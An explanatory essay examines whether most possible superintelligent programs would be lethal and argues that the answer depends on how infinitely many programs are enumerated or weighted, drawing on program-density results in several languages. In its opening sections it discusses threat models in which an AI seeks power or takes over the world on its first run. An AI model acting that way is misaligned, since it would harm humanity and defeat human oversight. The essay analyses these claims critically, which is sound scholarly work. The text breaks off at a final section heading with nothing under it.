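# Would most possible superintelligent programs cause human extinction? Why the answer depends on how the programs are counted

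## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

The claim that most possible superintelligences would wipe out humanity is a premise in one of the older arguments that artificial intelligence is dangerous. Its proponents hold that a machine far more capable than humans could have almost any goal, and that nearly all such goals, pursued hard enough, would be fatal to us. They conclude that the machine somebody eventually builds will probably be fatal too. Critics dispute both the premise and the step from it to the conclusion. A mathematical difficulty underlies both disputes, because there are infinitely many possible programs, and "most" of them has no meaning until somebody chooses a way of counting.

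### Anders's argument and his class study

A compact version of the argument comes from Geoff Anders's *AGI threat persuasion study* (2011). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad competence of the kind humans have, as opposed to skill at a single task. Anders called his version the "AGI Apocalypse Argument", and its last four steps run roughly as follows:

12. Take almost any goals that an AGI would have. If the AGI pursues them with an overwhelmingly large impact on the world, humans suffer a catastrophe.
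13. So an AGI with almost any goals, once somebody invents it, will bring catastrophe on humanity.
14. If step 13 is true and people are going to invent an AGI soon, an AGI catastrophe will follow soon.
15. So an AGI catastrophe will come soon.

Step 13 omits step 12's condition about overwhelming impact, so the argument needs a separate reason to think that an AGI would act on that scale. Step 15 follows only if humans will invent an AGI soon. The most important gap here is in the words "almost any", which allow for exceptions, whereas the catastrophe in step 15 is certain. Step 12 could be true and the outcome still good if the AGI humans invent is one of the exceptions.

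Anders taught this material to two undergraduate classes in the spring of 2011, in three sessions each. He wanted to bring the students as close as he could to believing that an AGI will soon cause human extinction, and he acknowledged using "rational and non-rational methods of persuasion". He had the students produce the ideas themselves. In one exercise, they made plans for an AGI whose goal was to become the best possible chess player, and they proposed that it study the rules and calculate moves. Anders objected that a thunderstorm could cut the power and end the project. A backup generator would solve that, but he then asked what the AGI would do if humans did not want to install one, which brought the chess plan into conflict with people.

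Students filled in a survey before and after. Afterwards they expected AGI to have a larger impact, and a worse one, than they had before, and the shift was statistically significant. Readers of *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, a post about the study on the discussion site LessWrong, were not all impressed. One asked for control groups, on the ground that a competent teacher who believes in a threat could raise almost any class's fear of it. Another, Michaelos, found an error in the data tables, which Anders corrected without changing his final conclusions. Anders told the critics that he had set out to test a method of persuasion. His surveys are therefore evidence about teaching, and they leave the truth of steps 12 to 15 where it was. (In the larger experiment behind Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, participants also came away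 somewhat more concerned about AI, and the effect was fairly stable a month later.)

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who then advised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had attacked the idea the autumn before the class. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, complained that he could find no clear statement of the argument, so he reconstructed it himself. In the text of the essay at IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, his reconstruction begins with the claim that a mind drawn at random from the space of all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans. It also includes the claims that human values are fragile and that an AGI may improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it. Unless the designers have proved their system safe, the argument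 goes, such a takeoff will probably end badly, with a superhuman system whose architecture is "drawn from the vast majority of mind-architectures" that do not suit human beings.

Goertzel thought the claim about random minds was reasonably plausible but was not convinced, and he agreed much less with the rest of the argument. He added that pointing to a frightening possibility is very different from having an argument that it is likely. The argument as he reconstructed it depends heavily on the word "drawn", because building a mind need not resemble picking one from a pool.

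### The exchange about crashing programs

A commenter raised that weakness almost as soon as LessWrong began discussing Anders's paper. The commenter said that the argument, as stated, appeared rather silly, because an argument of the same form "proves" that computer programs will crash, since almost any computer program crashes. The software people use mostly works, even though random symbols fed to a computer hardly ever make a working program.

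A second commenter made a simpler comparison, to books. Almost any string of characters is gibberish, so by the same reasoning, books should be gibberish too. For example, there are 26⁴ = 456,976 strings of four letters, and English has only a few thousand four-letter words, so roughly one string in a hundred is a word. But nobody infers that 99% of the four-letter groups in a newspaper will be nonsense.

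The commenter who brought up books wanted to mend the argument, however, and said it needed a reason to think that readable books are very hard to write and that a naive first attempt will almost certainly fail. The commenter said an analogous case exists for AGI, but Anders's argument did not include it. On this view, a low share of safe programs only hints that the builders have a small target to hit, and a forecast also depends on how well they can aim. Somebody replied that the record of engineers on first attempts is better evidence. Ships and bridges do kill people, the reply said, but unforeseen disasters such as the *Titanic* and the Tacoma Narrows bridge are a small fraction of the risks involved.

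Others defended the argument by accepting the analogy. One of them wrote that most computer programs do crash, and that people never see this because programmers test and modify the code until it stops crashing. That kind of debugging would be much harder with an AI that modifies itself. One commenter went further, claiming that a "seed AI", a system designed to improve itself, will try to take over the world the first time anyone runs it, and nobody will get the chance to debug it. Others replied that engineers would have better test equipment by then, that a seed AI would almost certainly crash quickly on its first run, and that the first machine intelligences would be stupid, so trustworthy machines would be available to keep cleverer new ones in check. The point about crashing drew the response that code so full of bugs would be absurdly unlikely to turn out friendly the first time its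 intelligent part worked.

A programmer can learn from a crash because the crash does little harm. Engineers can learn from early AI failures in the same way if those failures are mild, but not if the first capable system is also the first dangerous one. The commenters in 2011 had no direct evidence about which would happen. They disagreed about the order in which abilities and dangers would arrive, and counting possible programs would not have settled that.

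The commenter who had started the exchange made a general objection to the count, which was that the behaviour of a randomly chosen program reveals very little about real programs, because intelligent agents produce real programs by selection. Someone else took achieving a goal to mean bringing about some state of the world, and reasoned that because most possible states of the world contain no humans, success at most goals would seem to entail human extinction. They asked whether the commenter meant that most AGIs would *not* lead to extinction, even assuming that they could rapidly make themselves more intelligent.

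The commenter replied, "Questions about fractions of infinite sets require an enumeration strategy to be specified", and said that they do not make much sense otherwise. An enumeration is a list that gives every program a place. The commenter then chose the lexicographic (roughly, alphabetical) ordering of source code, restricted it to superintelligent programs, and answered, "no: I don't mean to imply that."

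The commenter declined to say that most superintelligent programs, listed in that way, would spare humanity, but did not say that most of them would kill everyone either. This is consistent with the commenter's earlier objection, which the reply did not withdraw, that a count of possible programs does not predict what people will build.

In strict dictionary (lexicographic) order, an infinite list of strings would begin a, aa, aaa and never reach b. The programming blog The Universe of Discourse (2026) explains that this order "just won't do" for infinite lists, so programmers use a different one. The commenter probably meant the usual substitute, which places shorter programs before longer ones and sorts programs of equal length alphabetically.

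### What the terms mean

A **program** is a finite string of symbols, in a particular language, that a computer can run. Teaching notes from the University of Miami show how to pair every string with a whole number, starting with 0 for the empty string, 1 for "a" and 2 for "b". Programs can be numbered the same way, so although there are infinitely many of them, each has a finite position in a single list.

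A **superintelligent program** is one that, on sufficient hardware, outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Restricting the question to superintelligence answers one of the objections from 2011, that apes have general intelligence and have not caused a catastrophe. Because the definition says "on sufficient hardware", a program might qualify as superintelligent and still accomplish nothing on any computer that people could build. An example comes from AIXI, a theoretical system that Goertzel described on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, in *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?* (2010). At every step, AIXI searches all programs for those that would give it the best chance of reaching its goal, and uses the shortest of them to choose the next action. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proved that a formal version is, in a mathematical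 sense, maximally intelligent, but it requires infinite computing power. A variant called AIXItl considers only programs shorter than a length L that run for less than a time T. With L and T set high enough, AIXItl might be superintelligent but useless in practice, even though its code is fairly short.

A **goal** is an outcome, or a kind of outcome, that a system's actions aim at. To reason about goals mathematically, theorists replace them with a **utility function**, which gives each possible outcome *w* a score U(*w*). An agent with this function prefers the action *a* with the highest expected score, which is the sum of P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*) over all outcomes, where P(*w* | *a*) is the probability of *w* given *a*. For the chess player in Anders's class, U could be 1 for every outcome in which it becomes the best possible player and 0 for every other. Two outcomes that differ only in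 whether humans are alive then receive the same score. Such a function contains no reason to protect people and no direct reason to harm them, so any harm would have to come from the means the agent chooses.

Counting programs is different from counting goals, because many programs can serve one goal, and a single program can serve whatever goal a user types in. Some programs contain nothing that corresponds to a utility function.

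A **lethal program** is a superintelligent program that would cause human extinction if somebody ran it in our world with the means to act. This is narrower than Anders's "catastrophe", which humanity might survive. The term also combines several events, and a program could seek power but fail to get it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, separates the reasons for thinking that AI systems might seek power, that they might obtain it, and that catastrophe could follow.

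Whether a program fails depends on much besides its code. Hardware matters, as AIXItl shows. Inputs matter too, since an interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives, is as dangerous or as harmless as that program. Access matters because the same code may control a laboratory or sit on a machine with no connection to anything. Rivals also matter, including the trustworthy machines that one of the LessWrong commenters expected to keep newcomers in check. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a related counterargument that humans plausibly dominate other species because they store and share information through culture and artifacts, not because of individual cognitive abilities. Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but do not appear to have dominated them.

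So whether a program is lethal depends on both the program and its situation. Counting lethal programs therefore requires holding the situation fixed. The definition above does this by assuming that every program has "the means to act", which critics of the argument may well dispute.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

With these terms one can separate three things that people may be asking when they ask whether superintelligence would kill us:

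- Is there at least one lethal program among the possible superintelligent programs?
- Are most of the possible superintelligent programs lethal?
- Will the superintelligent program that people actually build be lethal?

The least disputed question is whether any possible superintelligent program would cause human extinction. Even Goertzel accepted that in the worst case AGI could wipe out humanity. For the same reason, answering "yes" achieves little. A 2016 Econlib post objected that an AI's not being "automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, and that the argument needed a non-trivial chance of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI threatens humanity, agreed in the comments that "only probabilities matter". A commenter on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* made a similar complaint about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more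 or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The commenter wrote that AI researchers could blunt the thesis's force just by talking about what is possible in practice instead of in theory.

A toy case shows that the other two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose there were only a hundred possible superintelligent programs, so that "most" had its everyday meaning. If ninety-nine were lethal, the builders might still end up with the harmless one, because they had tested for harmlessness and thrown the others away. If only one were lethal, they might end up with that one, because it was the cheapest to make or did best on the tests they used. A lethal program exists in both cases, and in both the program that gets built is unlike most of the possible ones. Different building methods could reverse either outcome, even with the same hundred programs.

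If most possible programs are lethal, or if the one people build is, then at least one lethal program is possible. But neither of the first two claims implies the other. Arguing from a lethal majority to a lethal program being built requires a premise about the builders, either that their methods are something like picking a program at random or that the harmless programs are too hard for them to find. For present-day systems, whether either premise holds depends on training, the automated process that adjusts a system until it performs well.

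## What does "most" mean when there are infinitely many programs?

If there were only a hundred superintelligent programs, we could find out whether most of them are lethal by counting the lethal ones and the others and comparing the totals. This method doesn't work when there are infinitely many programs.

Suppose at least one lethal superintelligent program and at least one harmless one are possible. A programmer can add a comment, which is a line the computer skips, to either program without changing what it does. Each added comment makes a new program, and there is no limit to how many can be added. So there are infinitely many programs of each kind.

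The lethal and harmless programs can also be paired one to one. We can put all programs in a single list, then pair the first lethal program with the first harmless one, the second with the second, and so on. Both sets are infinite, so every program has a partner.

Galileo described this puzzle in 1638, when he compared the perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) with all the whole numbers. The squares are only part of the whole numbers, yet each number can be paired with its own square. In *On the Limits of Comparing Subset Sizes within N*, the philosopher Wenmackers explains that people judge size by two principles, that a part is smaller than the whole and that sets whose members pair off are equal. The principles always agree for finite sets but can conflict for infinite ones, so we must give one up. Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sizes keeps the pairing test. By that test there are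 as many lethal programs as harmless ones, but this result is useless here because any two infinite sets of programs are equal by that test. It would still hold if only one superintelligent program in a million were lethal in every finite sample anyone took.

### Why no fair draw exists

One might instead treat "most" as a claim about chance. Draw a program at random, favouring none, and ask how likely it is to be lethal. The philosopher of science John Norton calls a device that would make such a draw an infinite lottery machine, since it picks one of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on without favour. In ordinary probability theory it cannot work, and the proof in Norton (2017), in *How to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine*, takes three lines:

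1. A fair draw gives every program the same probability ε, and the probabilities of all the programs must add up to 1.
2. If ε is greater than 0, the sum is infinite. (With ε at one in a billion, the first two billion programs already add up to 2.)
3. If ε is 0, the sum is 0.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed avoiding this problem by weakening the rule for adding probabilities. Ordinary probability theory is countably additive, which means that you can add up the probabilities of an infinite list of separate outcomes. De Finetti kept only finite additivity, which lets you add up any finite number of them. Each program can then have probability 0 while the whole list has probability 1, because the total no longer has to equal the sum of infinitely many zeros.

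Many finitely additive probabilities of this kind exist, and they can give different answers to the same question. In *On the probability that two random integers are coprime*, Lei and Kadane (2018) studied the chance that two random whole numbers have no common factor above 1. Under one interpretation of "random", the chance is 6/π², about 61%, but under two others it can be any number from 0 to 6/π².

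These understandings differ in what they ask of a fair draw. *On the probability that two random integers are coprime* sets them out:

- **Limiting frequency.** If the share of a set among the first *n* numbers settles down as *n* grows, the set's probability must equal that limit.
- **Shift invariance.** Adding 1 to every number in a set must leave its probability unchanged.
- **Residue classes.** Numbers that leave the same remainder on division by *k* must have probability 1/*k*, so that the even numbers get 1/2 and the multiples of three get 1/3.

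Limiting frequency is the strictest of these, but it does not determine the probability of any set whose share never settles. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) proposes a stricter notion that fixes the probability of more sets, though Wenmackers points out that some remain undetermined. She adds that mathematicians can prove that a finitely additive probability covering every set exists, but cannot write one down. *The uniform distributions puzzle* gives the same reason for doubting the practical relevance of such probabilities.

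A more basic problem for programs is that all three requirements refer to a program's number, so someone must number the programs before applying the requirements. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) proposes giving every ticket in the lottery an infinitely small probability greater than zero, but applying this to programs also requires numbering them first. If a set has a limiting share in the chosen numbering, its probability under this proposal equals that share or differs from it by an infinitely small amount.

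### Norton's infinite lottery

Norton draws a more radical conclusion in *The Material Theory of Induction*. He takes a fair lottery to be one in which rearranging the labels on the outcomes leaves the chances unchanged, a condition he calls label independence. He shows that when there are infinitely many outcomes, no probability can satisfy this condition, not even a finitely additive one.

He first swaps the odd labels with the even ones, which shows that odd and even numbers have the same chance. He then splits the numbers into four sets by taking every fourth number, starting from 1 (1, 5, 9 and so on), 2, 3 or 4. The same kind of swap shows that all four sets have the same chance. But because the sets are infinite, he can also move all the odd labels onto the first set and all the even labels onto the other three together. Since odd and even have the same chance, the first set has the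 same chance as the other three combined, whereas a probability would have to give 1/4 to the first set and 3/4 to the others.

So Norton gives up probabilities for such lotteries. He instead gives the same value, which he reads as "as likely as not", to every infinite set that leaves infinitely many items outside it. The lethal programs get this value, but so do the harmless ones and the lethal programs whose place in the list is divisible by a million. The value is therefore different from a probability of one half, and nobody could use it to say that most programs are lethal.

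Other philosophers, including Wenmackers, would rather give up label independence than finite additivity. The physicist Edwin Jaynes had earlier objected to this whole kind of problem. In a passage Norton quotes, Jaynes holds that an infinite set has no properties in probability theory until someone specifies the limiting process that builds it up from finite sets. He wrote that the probability that a whole number is even can be anything between 0 and 1, depending on that process. Norton replies that science contains infinite sets with no preferred order. His example is eternal inflation, a cosmological theory in which infinitely many "pocket universes" form and, according to *Eternal inflation* (2018), "no unique probability measure is recoverable". Parker (2020), in *Comparative Infinite Lottery Logic*, notes that Norton's logic is useless for judging theories of the multiverse by such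 chances.

The same problem arises for the fine-tuning argument, which infers a designer from the narrow range of physical constants that permit life. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001) objected in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument* that a narrow range does not make life improbable, because nobody can spread probability evenly over an unlimited range of values.

Programs seem to me a better case for Jaynes than pocket universes are.

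Every program has a length, and only finitely many programs have any given length, so an obvious way to build up the infinite set is to take all programs up to length *n* and let *n* grow. Label independence would rule out using length this way. Using length is still a choice, though, and other ways of building up the same set give different answers.

### Density, and what reordering does to it

For any enumeration, consider the fraction of the first *n* entries that have some property. If that fraction approaches a single number as *n* grows, that number is the property's density along that enumeration.

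In the usual order 1, 2, 3, 4, the even numbers have density 1/2. There are 5 of them among the first 10 numbers and 500 among the first 1,000. Now list the same numbers differently, with one even number after every nine odd ones:

1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, **2**, 19, 21, 23, 25, 27, 29, 31, 33, 35, **4**, ...

Every whole number still appears exactly once. The number 2 comes 10th, 4 comes 20th, and 1,000,000 comes 5,000,000th. But only 1 of the first 10 entries is even, and 100 of the first 1,000, so the even numbers now have density 1/10.

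Reordering can also change the density of sets other than the even numbers. Brech, Brendle and Telles (2024) state in *Density cardinals* that, for any infinite set of whole numbers with an infinite complement, one can reorder the whole numbers so that the set has any chosen density from 0 to 1, or no defined density. They compare this to Riemann's theorem that rearranging the terms of certain infinite sums can make them add up to any number.

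A simple recipe produces most of these densities. To give lethal programs a density of 30% among superintelligent ones, we build the list one entry at a time, adding the next unused lethal program whenever the lethal share so far is below 30% and the next unused harmless one otherwise. After *n* entries, the number of lethal programs is always within one of 0.3*n*, so their share approaches 30%. To give them a density of 0, we put them only in places 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which become increasingly rare. To give them no density, we add lethal programs until they make up 90% of the list, then harmless ones until the lethal share drops to 10%, and keep alternating.

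The recipe works only if there are infinitely many lethal programs and infinitely many harmless ones. If every superintelligent program were lethal, the density of lethal programs would be 1 in every order. But Anders's phrase "almost any goals" allows for exceptions, and adding different comments to a single harmless program produces infinitely many harmless programs, since comments don't change what a program does.

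A computer could get the same result as the recipe without sorting lethal programs from harmless ones, which nobody can do. Astor (2014), in *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness*, proves that if a computer can list the members of an infinite set, it can also reorder the whole collection so that the set has density 1. Copies of one program with more and more comments added form such a set. Given one lethal program, a computer could therefore list all programs so that almost every entry is a copy of it, by reserving places 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for everything else. It could do the same with copies of a harmless superintelligent program, if given one.

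Astor concedes that such orderings are usually "highly artificial", and he proposes a stricter notion, intrinsic density. A set has intrinsic density only if its density is the same in every order a computer could produce. Some sets meet this condition, but the set of lethal programs does not, because it has density 1 in the first of the two lists just described and density 0 in the second. Intrinsic density therefore cannot support the claim about superintelligence.

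### Listing shorter programs first

The LessWrong commenter of 2011 probably meant length-first order, since strict dictionary order would list a, aa, aaa and so on without ever reaching b. For strings of 0s and 1s, length-first order starts with the empty string and continues 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000. To apply it to superintelligence, one removes every program that is not superintelligent and computes the share of the remaining programs that would cause human extinction.

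Length-first order gives nearly all the influence to long programs, even though it looks neutral. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length exactly *n*, and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of length *n* or less, counting the empty one. So about half of all the strings up to any given length have exactly that length, such as 1,024 out of 2,047 when *n* = 10. The ten longest lengths account for about 99.9% of the strings up to a large limit. With an alphabet of 256 symbols, one for each value of a byte, the longest length alone accounts for 99.6%.

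Short programs therefore have no effect on a density. Deleting every superintelligent program shorter than a billion bits, including any that people might plausibly write, would not change the density of lethal programs.

There may also be no density to find. Take a property that has nothing to do with danger, such as having an odd length. Among binary strings up to length 10, 682 of 2,047 have an odd length, or 33%. Up to length 11 the count is 2,730 of 4,095, or 67%. The share swings between about a third and two thirds forever. (Wenmackers gives the same example for whole numbers written in binary.)

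Even the alphabetical tie-break can matter. Exactly half of the strings of each length above zero start with 0, but the list puts those strings first within each length. Their share of the list so far rises to about two thirds halfway through each length and falls back to a half by the end, so it never settles at a density of 1/2.

### Three repairs and what they leave to choice

There are three usual ways to give "most" a meaning despite this. One is to pick an enumeration of the programs and use density along it. This requires defending both the enumeration and the programming language, since a program can be short in one language and long in another. Even then, the density may not exist.

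Another way is to set a length limit and count every program up to it equally. The count is finite, so it gives an answer if any superintelligent program fits under the limit. It also suits physical computers, which have limited memory. But the answer can depend on the limit chosen. For example, odd-length strings go from a clear minority to a clear majority when the limit rises from 10 to 11. If the limit is just high enough to admit a single superintelligent program, the lethal share will be either 0% or 100%.

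As the limit grows, this count becomes a kind of density again, without the problem of alphabetical order. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, use a similar measure, the share among programs of size exactly *n*. Their programs are for Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. They start with the simpler question of how many programs contain no instruction to halt.

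A machine with *n* states needs 2*n* rules, one for each state and each symbol, 0 or 1, that it might read. Each rule gives the next state, a symbol to write, and a direction to move. If "halt" counts as a possible next state, each rule has 4(*n* + 1) options, of which 4*n* avoid halting. The share of programs with no halting rule is therefore (*n*/(*n* + 1))²ⁿ. It is 25% for one state, 14.9% for ten and 13.7% for a hundred, and it approaches 1/*e*², about 13.5%, so a count at any large size gives nearly the same answer. But Hamkins and Miasnikov warn that such results can depend on details of a formalism that nobody otherwise cares about, such as whether text with syntax errors counts as a program.

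The remaining fix is to give up equal treatment and use a prior, a set of unequal weights that sum to one. For example, the first program in a list could get weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Every property then has a definite probability, but that probability depends almost entirely on a few programs near the start of the list. In this example, the first seven carry more than 99% of the weight. Some concentration like this is unavoidable, because whenever infinitely many weights sum to one, a finite number of them make up at least 99% of the total. The choice of prior determines which programs get that weight, and the rules of probability allow putting 99% on a single lethal program or on a single harmless one.

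Small choices in defining a prior can change the result as much as large ones. Norton describes a scheme, due to Spielman, that builds a binary number by tossing a coin for each digit and, after each digit, tossing a second coin to decide whether to stop. Half of the strings it produces have length 1, a quarter have length 2, and so on, so the probability of an odd length is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ..., which is 2/3. Tossing the stopping coin once before the first digit as well makes the empty string possible and halves the probability of every other length, so the probability of an odd length drops to 1/3. Choosing a prior thus requires a reason for preferring some weights to others. The best-known candidate is the simplicity prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

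## Do natural programming languages agree on what most programs do?

Nobody would choose to list programs by putting copies of a single one everywhere except at places 1, 4, 9 and 16, so a defender of the claim about superintelligence could dismiss such reorderings as tricks. If counting programs in any language that people have devised for ordinary reasons led to the same conclusion about what most programs do, we would have some reason to trust that conclusion, whatever the artificial lists showed.

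We can test this on a simpler property than lethality, which is whether a program halts, or eventually finishes. Some programs never do, such as one that starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 until the total is negative. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Mathematicians have still studied what share of programs halt in several languages, and their answers include 0%, 100% and no settled share.

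### Machines that fall off the tape

Hamkins and Miasnikov counted the Turing machine programs with no halting rule and also worked out how many programs halt. Their machines use a tape that has a left end and extends forever to the right. Every cell initially holds a 0, and the head that reads and writes symbols starts on the leftmost cell. If a rule moves the head left from that cell, the head falls off the tape and the computation ends. Hamkins and Miasnikov do not count this as halting, because the machine never reaches its halt state.

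Picking a program with *n* states at random amounts to filling in each of its rules at random. The argument then has four steps:

1. A machine with very many states keeps entering new ones. After *k* steps without a repeat it has used *k* + 1 states, so *n* − *k* − 1 of the *n* + 1 possible next states are new and are not "halt". With a billion states, more than 99.9% of programs get through 1,000 steps, or fall off the tape sooner, without halting or repeating a state.
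2. In a new state, the machine follows a rule it has never used before. Half the possible rules move the head left and half move it right, so the head wanders as if someone were tossing a coin for each move.
3. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk of this kind keeps coming back to where it started. On a tape with an end, it therefore falls off eventually with probability 1. It does so on the first step half the time, and within 1,000 steps about 97.5% of the time.
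4. For any target below 100%, one can choose enough steps for the walk to fall off that often, and then enough states for the machine to behave like a random walk for that long.

So almost every program falls off the tape before it halts or repeats a state, and the programs that halt have density 0. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that the density is 1 if falling off counts as halting, though every machine behaves the same under either definition.

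The proof also works for larger alphabets, for several tapes, and for machines that move around an endless two-dimensional grid with one broken cell that stops any machine landing on it. But it fails for tapes that are infinite in both directions, which are just as common in textbooks, because they have no end to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov called this dependence on the model "unsatisfactory". *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) left open whether anything similar holds for two-way tapes, and Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, still described the question as open. Halting cannot have density 1 on a two-way tape, however, because about 13.5% of large programs have no halting rule and so run forever there.

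### When a side issue decides the count

Falling off a tape has little to do with what people want from a program, but other languages have quirks of their own. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) describes several cases in which a trivial feature of a language determines what most programs do. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result".

For C++, a widely used programming language, Valmari proves that valid programs make up a vanishing share of all strings, so the syntax errors that Hamkins and Miasnikov warned about decide the count. If you type a 0 after a complete C++ program, nothing you add after it can make the result valid, so every valid program rules out some of the longer strings that begin with it. If only valid programs are counted, another side issue dominates the count, because almost all long C++ programs contain comments.

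Valmari also invents a language called SpaciousC++. A SpaciousC++ program runs as it would in C++ if its first half consists of spaces, and otherwise halts at once. Anything one can write in C++ can be written in SpaciousC++ by adding spaces, but almost every SpaciousC++ program halts immediately.

Hamkins and Miasnikov prove more generally that for any set of whole numbers, there is another that is exactly as hard to compute and has any density you like, or no density at all. For example, to get an equally hard set with density 10%, we can include 2ⁿ exactly when *n* belongs to the original set and, among the remaining numbers, include just the multiples of ten. A computer that could determine which numbers belong to one set could then do the same for the other. The powers of two are too rare to affect the density, so it is 10%. We therefore can't infer anything about how often the answer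 to a question is yes from how hard the question is.

### Two languages of equal power

Most programs do opposite things in two much-studied languages that have no tape to fall off. One is the lambda calculus, which the logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s. Its programs, called terms, come in three forms: a variable such as *x*; a function λ*x*.*t*, which takes an input *x* and returns *t*; and an application *t u*, which gives the input *u* to *t*. Running a term means replacing variables with inputs, so (λ*x*.*x x*) *y* becomes *y y*. The term (λ*x*.*x x*)(λ*x*.*x x*) becomes itself, so it runs forever. A large term may allow replacements in several places, and a term is **strongly normalising** if it finishes whatever order the replacements are made in.

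The other language is combinatory logic, which does without variables. Its programs, called combinators, consist of the symbols S, K and I joined by application, and they run by three rules:

- I *u* becomes *u*.
- K *u v* becomes *u*, so *v* disappears.
- S *u v w* becomes *u w* (*v w*).

The lambda calculus and combinatory logic can express the same computations, and translations in both directions preserve strong normalisation. Yet *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* (David, Grygiel and colleagues, 2013) proves that strongly normalising programs have density 1 in the lambda calculus and density 0 in combinatory logic.

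Any fixed combinator appears somewhere inside almost every large one, just as any given word turns up in a long enough random text. One such combinator is S I I (S I I), which turns back into itself when evaluated. A large random combinator contains about one copy of it for every 750,000 applications, so nearly all combinators with many millions of applications contain at least one. Evaluation never finishes if it keeps working on that copy.

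Lambda terms behave differently because of how David and colleagues measure size. They count each λ and each application, but not variables. A λ near the top of a term gives every variable below it one more λ to refer to, so most terms of a given large size begin with a long chain of λs. For example, if the looping term (λ*x*.*x x*)(λ*x*.*x x*) is placed under 1,000 other λs, each of its four variables could refer to any of 1,001 λs, and the term loops only if all four refer to the nearest one. If the references are random, the probability of this is less than one in a trillion. Larger terms have more places where the loop could occur, but they also have more λs at the top, and the loop becomes rarer overall. David and colleagues prove that any fixed term whose variables all refer to its own λs is missing from almost every large term. They also show that almost all large terms have a simple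 branching shape that guarantees they finish.

The two results are compatible because translation changes the size of a program. Translating a lambda term into combinators can make it exponentially larger. Translating combinators into lambda terms increases their size only proportionally, but the set of translated combinators has density 0 among lambda terms. A typical program in one language is therefore not the translation of a typical program in the other.

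Even within the lambda calculus, the answer can change when variables add to a term's size. In a notation due to Nicolaas de Bruijn, a number replaces each variable and shows which λ it refers to: 0 for the nearest one, 1 for the next one out, and so on. If these numbers are written as tally marks, a variable takes more symbols the further away its λ is. In *A natural counting of lambda terms*, Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues (2015) count all these symbols and find that strongly normalising terms have density 0.

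With that measure, most variables refer to a λ close by. According to *Statistical properties of lambda terms* (2018), the average number in a large random term is about 0.42. Small self-contained pieces, including loops, are common again, and *Combinatorics of λ-terms* (2016) shows that any fixed piece appears in almost every large term. The two counts cover slightly different terms, since the one with tally marks also includes terms with variables that refer to no λ. Both measures of size seem natural, and neither seems clearly right for asking what programs usually do.

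Whether a combinator finishes can also depend on the order in which one applies the rules. K I (S I I (S I I)) contains the loop, but it finishes if one applies the rule for K, which discards the loop and leaves I. It runs forever if one keeps working on the loop instead. Bendkowski, Grygiel and Zaionc (2016), in *On the likelihood of normalisation in combinatory logic*, asked what share of combinators made from S and K alone have at least one way to finish. They calculated that, when one always works from the left, 9.0% finish in exactly one step, 6.4% in exactly two, and so on up to seven steps (2.8%). These add up to 34%, so at least 34% of these combinators have a way to finish.

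At least a third of large combinators can finish, and the true share is probably much higher. In a supercomputer experiment, all but 176 of 1,200 random combinators with 50 million applications each finished within 1,000 steps. The conjectured share is about 85%. So perhaps most large combinators can finish, although almost none finish in every order of evaluation.

### Languages that waste no space

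Counting programs can fail to give a stable answer even in languages without the wastefulness of SpaciousC++, which doubles the length of every C++ program. Bienvenu and colleagues call a language optimal if, compared with any other language, its shortest program for each output is longer by at most a fixed number of bits. They prove that in every optimal language, the share of programs up to length *n* that halt does not approach a limit as *n* grows.

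The proof starts from *H*, the number of programs of at most *n* bits that halt. Anyone who knew *n* and *H* could run all programs of at most *n* bits in parallel until *H* of them had halted. They would then have every output that a program of that length can produce, and could name a string not among them. But such a string takes more than *n* bits to describe, so *H* must contain about *n* bits of information.

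The halting share does not approach a limit. If it did, a computer could make one guess at the share for each length *n*, sweeping back and forth between 0 and 1 in ever finer steps. The guess would come as close to the limit as we like, infinitely often. Each time, the computer would get the leading digits of *H* from *n* alone, so *H* would contain less information than it must.

The share of programs that halt varies widely between optimal languages. Bienvenu and colleagues show that one can take an optimal language, put a 0 in front of every program, and make every string that starts with 1 halt immediately. The new language is still optimal, because each program is only one bit longer, but at least half of its programs halt. After ten rounds, more than 99.9% do. If the strings that start with 1 run forever instead, ten rounds bring the share that halt below 0.1%.

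Valmari proves that in C++, too, the share of program-input pairs that halt does not approach a limit when programs with comments are left out.

Languages also differ in how they treat text after the end of a program. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay consider self-delimiting languages, in which no program is the beginning of another. The share of *N*-bit strings that are halting programs in these languages goes to 0 as *N* grows, because a long string is increasingly likely to be a shorter halting program with extra text, which doesn't count as a program. Valmari considers languages that ignore this extra text. The same strings then count as programs, and most long programs are short ones followed by junk, so the share that halt when given no input approaches a value above 0.

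### From halting to lethality

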